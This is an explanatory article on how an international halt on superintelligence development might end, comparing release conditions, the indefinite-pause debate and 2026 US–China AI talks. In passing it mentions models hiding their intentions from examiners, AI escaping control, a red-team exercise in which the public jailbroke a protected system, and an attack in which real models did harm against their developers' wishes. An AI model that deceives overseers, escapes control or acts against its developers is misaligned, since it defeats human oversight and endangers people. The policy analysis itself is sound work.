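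The draft has also become dated. In August 2025, its designers judged that existing models couldn't obviously do much to advance AI research by running alone, but AI agents now do a growing share of that research. The designers warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if models improved before an agreement took effect. A government that signed the draft today would need to know what its rival's existing models were working on, as well as whether the rival was training new ones.

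### Who would end the halt

None of the draft's fifteen articles specifies when the halt would end. The agreement would last indefinitely, with a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the halt but leave the details open.

- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
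- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A single AI project, under global monitoring, proceeds with due caution.

They add that leaders may also want solutions to unemployment, the concentration of power and other problems. Each added condition lengthens the wait. If five independent conditions each had a 70% chance of being met within 20 years, the chance of meeting all five in that time would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

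The Executive Council would make the decision. It could amend the agreement only by consensus, and the United States and China could each veto a change to the training limits. Either could therefore keep the halt going for any reason, including fear that the other would win the race that followed. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but this wouldn't free it from the halt. It would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries could still attack any facility where it tried to build superintelligence.

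### Four possible release conditions

Diplomats would have little precedent for such an agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The treaties mainly have rules for individual countries that want to leave. North Korea, for example, announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many other members don't recognise it.

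Finke assumes a limit on computing power like MIRI's and discusses several ways it could end. The table gives judgements on how four of these apply to a long wait.

| Release condition | Clarity | Exposure to political pressure | Could it be met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus that alignment methods work | Low until governments choose the experts, the question and the majority | High, because governments appoint the experts | Yes, if research succeeds and experts come to agree |
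| Mathematical proof of safety | High once someone has defined what to prove | Low for the proof, higher for the definition | Perhaps for limited systems; very doubtful for general ones |
| Forecast of catastrophe with and without the agreement | A clear number that nobody can check in time | High | Yes, but sometimes for bad reasons |
| Tests based on current practice | Fairly high | Moderate, because developers can train for the tests | Probably, though passing may show little about superintelligence |

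An expert council could weigh many kinds of evidence, but its members might care most about AI escaping control while a government cared most about unemployment. Finke expects governments to be reluctant to give up the final decision. During the halt, the council would also have evidence only from permitted models, even after years of research.

A mathematical proof of safety would suit two governments that distrust each other, because each could check it on its own computers. Finke cites a plan by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that would use interpretability to extract the algorithm a network has learned. Engineers would then turn it into a program that carries a proof that it meets stated safety requirements. The proof could rule out a harmful output or limit its probability. Nobody knows how to do this for a frontier model, and many developers treat it as impossible. Someone would also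 have to define harm precisely enough for a proof, and a system could satisfy a poor definition and still be dangerous.

The forecast would compare the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years if the agreement continued and if it ended. Presumably the agreement should continue if it substantially reduces the risk and end when it no longer does. Finke's paper states this rule backwards, ending the agreement if the risk is substantially lower with it in place.

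Even the corrected rule can fail. Suppose the risk is 30% without the agreement and 10% with it, so the halt continues. If research then makes AI safer and the figures fall to 3% and 2%, ending the halt is reasonable. But if secret projects spread and the figures become 30% and 29%, the rule also ends the halt, even though the risk without the agreement is as high as before. The result also depends on how forecasts are combined. If five experts think the agreement lowers the risk by 1, 2, 5, 20 and 40 percentage points, the median is 5 and the average is 13.6. With a cutoff of 10 points, the halt ends if the rule uses the median and continues if it uses the average.

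An advantage of tests based on current practice is that people have already tried them. Finke describes one in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty could require a capable system to pass such a test, but the result would depend heavily on how many people tried and for how long. The test would also cover misuse rather than a model's own goals. To address a model's goals, Finke suggests requiring a complete list of the features that explain its outputs, which has the same difficulties as other interpretability milestones.

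Governments could also wait for a period without AI accidents before ending the halt. One database lists 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Anyone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an incident, and a lack of accidents with limited models wouldn't show that stronger ones were safe.

Finke doesn't choose among these conditions. The paper recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose release conditions. If the countries couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. Any country could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Unlike MIRI's draft, which keeps the halt in force during a deadlock, Finke's plan seems to let a deadlock end it, so a government that wanted to resume would only have to reject every proposal. Developers who expected the halt to expire could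 also spend its final years preparing for a rush.

### The objection that the halt would never end

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023), AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a pause could easily become permanent. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no predictable end date. If companies had to prove their systems safe, he doubted that they could do so within decades, or perhaps even centuries, without an "incredible breakthrough" in interpretability, because a model might hide its intentions even under close examination.

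He also thought a temporary pause would tend to grow. In 2011 Germany suspended nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. People worried about their jobs might defend an AI pause after the safety concerns had faded. Governments might also extend the pause because they feared a sudden jump in capability when it ended.

Barnett expected the drawbacks of a pause to grow over time and the benefits of further research to shrink. People would wait longer for cures and greater wealth. Enforcement would have to become more intrusive as training became cheaper, and he thought a pause lasting more than a few decades might need a global police state. He cited an estimate of the brain's computing power which suggests that human-level AI could eventually take only about 10²⁴ operations to train. This is also the upper limit in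 MIRI's draft. If the estimate is right, the limit would one day allow the systems it was meant to delay, unless the research ban held or the limit was lowered.

Mowshowitz agrees that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, but he wants the risk reduced to an acceptable level, as with other technologies. This condition could be met in principle, though people would argue over what is acceptable. Another reply in the 2023 debate was that a pause could end gradually, with experts allowing particular kinds of AI as they became satisfied with them. Finke similarly imagines raising the limit in steps, which would also reduce the sudden jump that Barnett feared.

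Barnett's own examples include pauses that did end. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms soon after it began, and Scher and colleagues point to the safety guidelines from a 1975 conference. Researchers could describe the precautions they needed then, but they can't yet do so for superintelligence. The example is therefore better support for a halt that ends once known safeguards are in place than for one that ends only when researchers make a discovery.

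Scher and colleagues accept that the halt might last decades. They think five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they prefer an agreement that allows a long halt to one that might expire too soon. They respond to the fear of a police state by arguing that the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of the first superintelligence. Others see no need for such an agreement to end. According to Finke, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute behind the statement, has argued that people should never develop certain levels of capability.

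Barnett agreed that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. He still rejected such a state because the arguments for catastrophe seemed abstract to him and GPT-4 appeared to understand ordinary morality and act on it. The Hugging Face attack has since weakened that reasoning. It is concrete evidence that real models can do serious harm against their developers' wishes, though it is not evidence that they were secretly planning to take over. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can still reasonably prefer the risk of continuing development over a halt that might outlast everyone now alive.

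### The American and Chinese talks

Any of these agreements would need both the United States and China. When Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met at the White House on September 24, 2026, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times (*‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two governments then announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

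The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name doesn't mean the talks are about limiting superintelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term. The Chinese government's text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still refers to an "AI Dialogue".

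Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but didn't define it. The United States tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the two leaders as still divided over international rules.

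The most specific result concerned military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

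MIRI's researchers imagine six stages on the way to safe superintelligence. The military understanding resembles the first stage's promises about forbidden uses, and the incident channel resembles part of the second stage. The two countries would also use the second stage to report their most important AI systems to each other every year and give notice of large training runs. Neither step appears in the reports of the two summits. Negotiations over training limits come in the third stage, a treaty in the fourth, and the research needed to lift it in the fifth.

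Governments could start discussing a release condition before they have a treaty. Finke suggests asking AI experts in both countries which risks worry them and which safety methods they find most promising. Finke expects many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but the survey might reveal some unexpected agreement.
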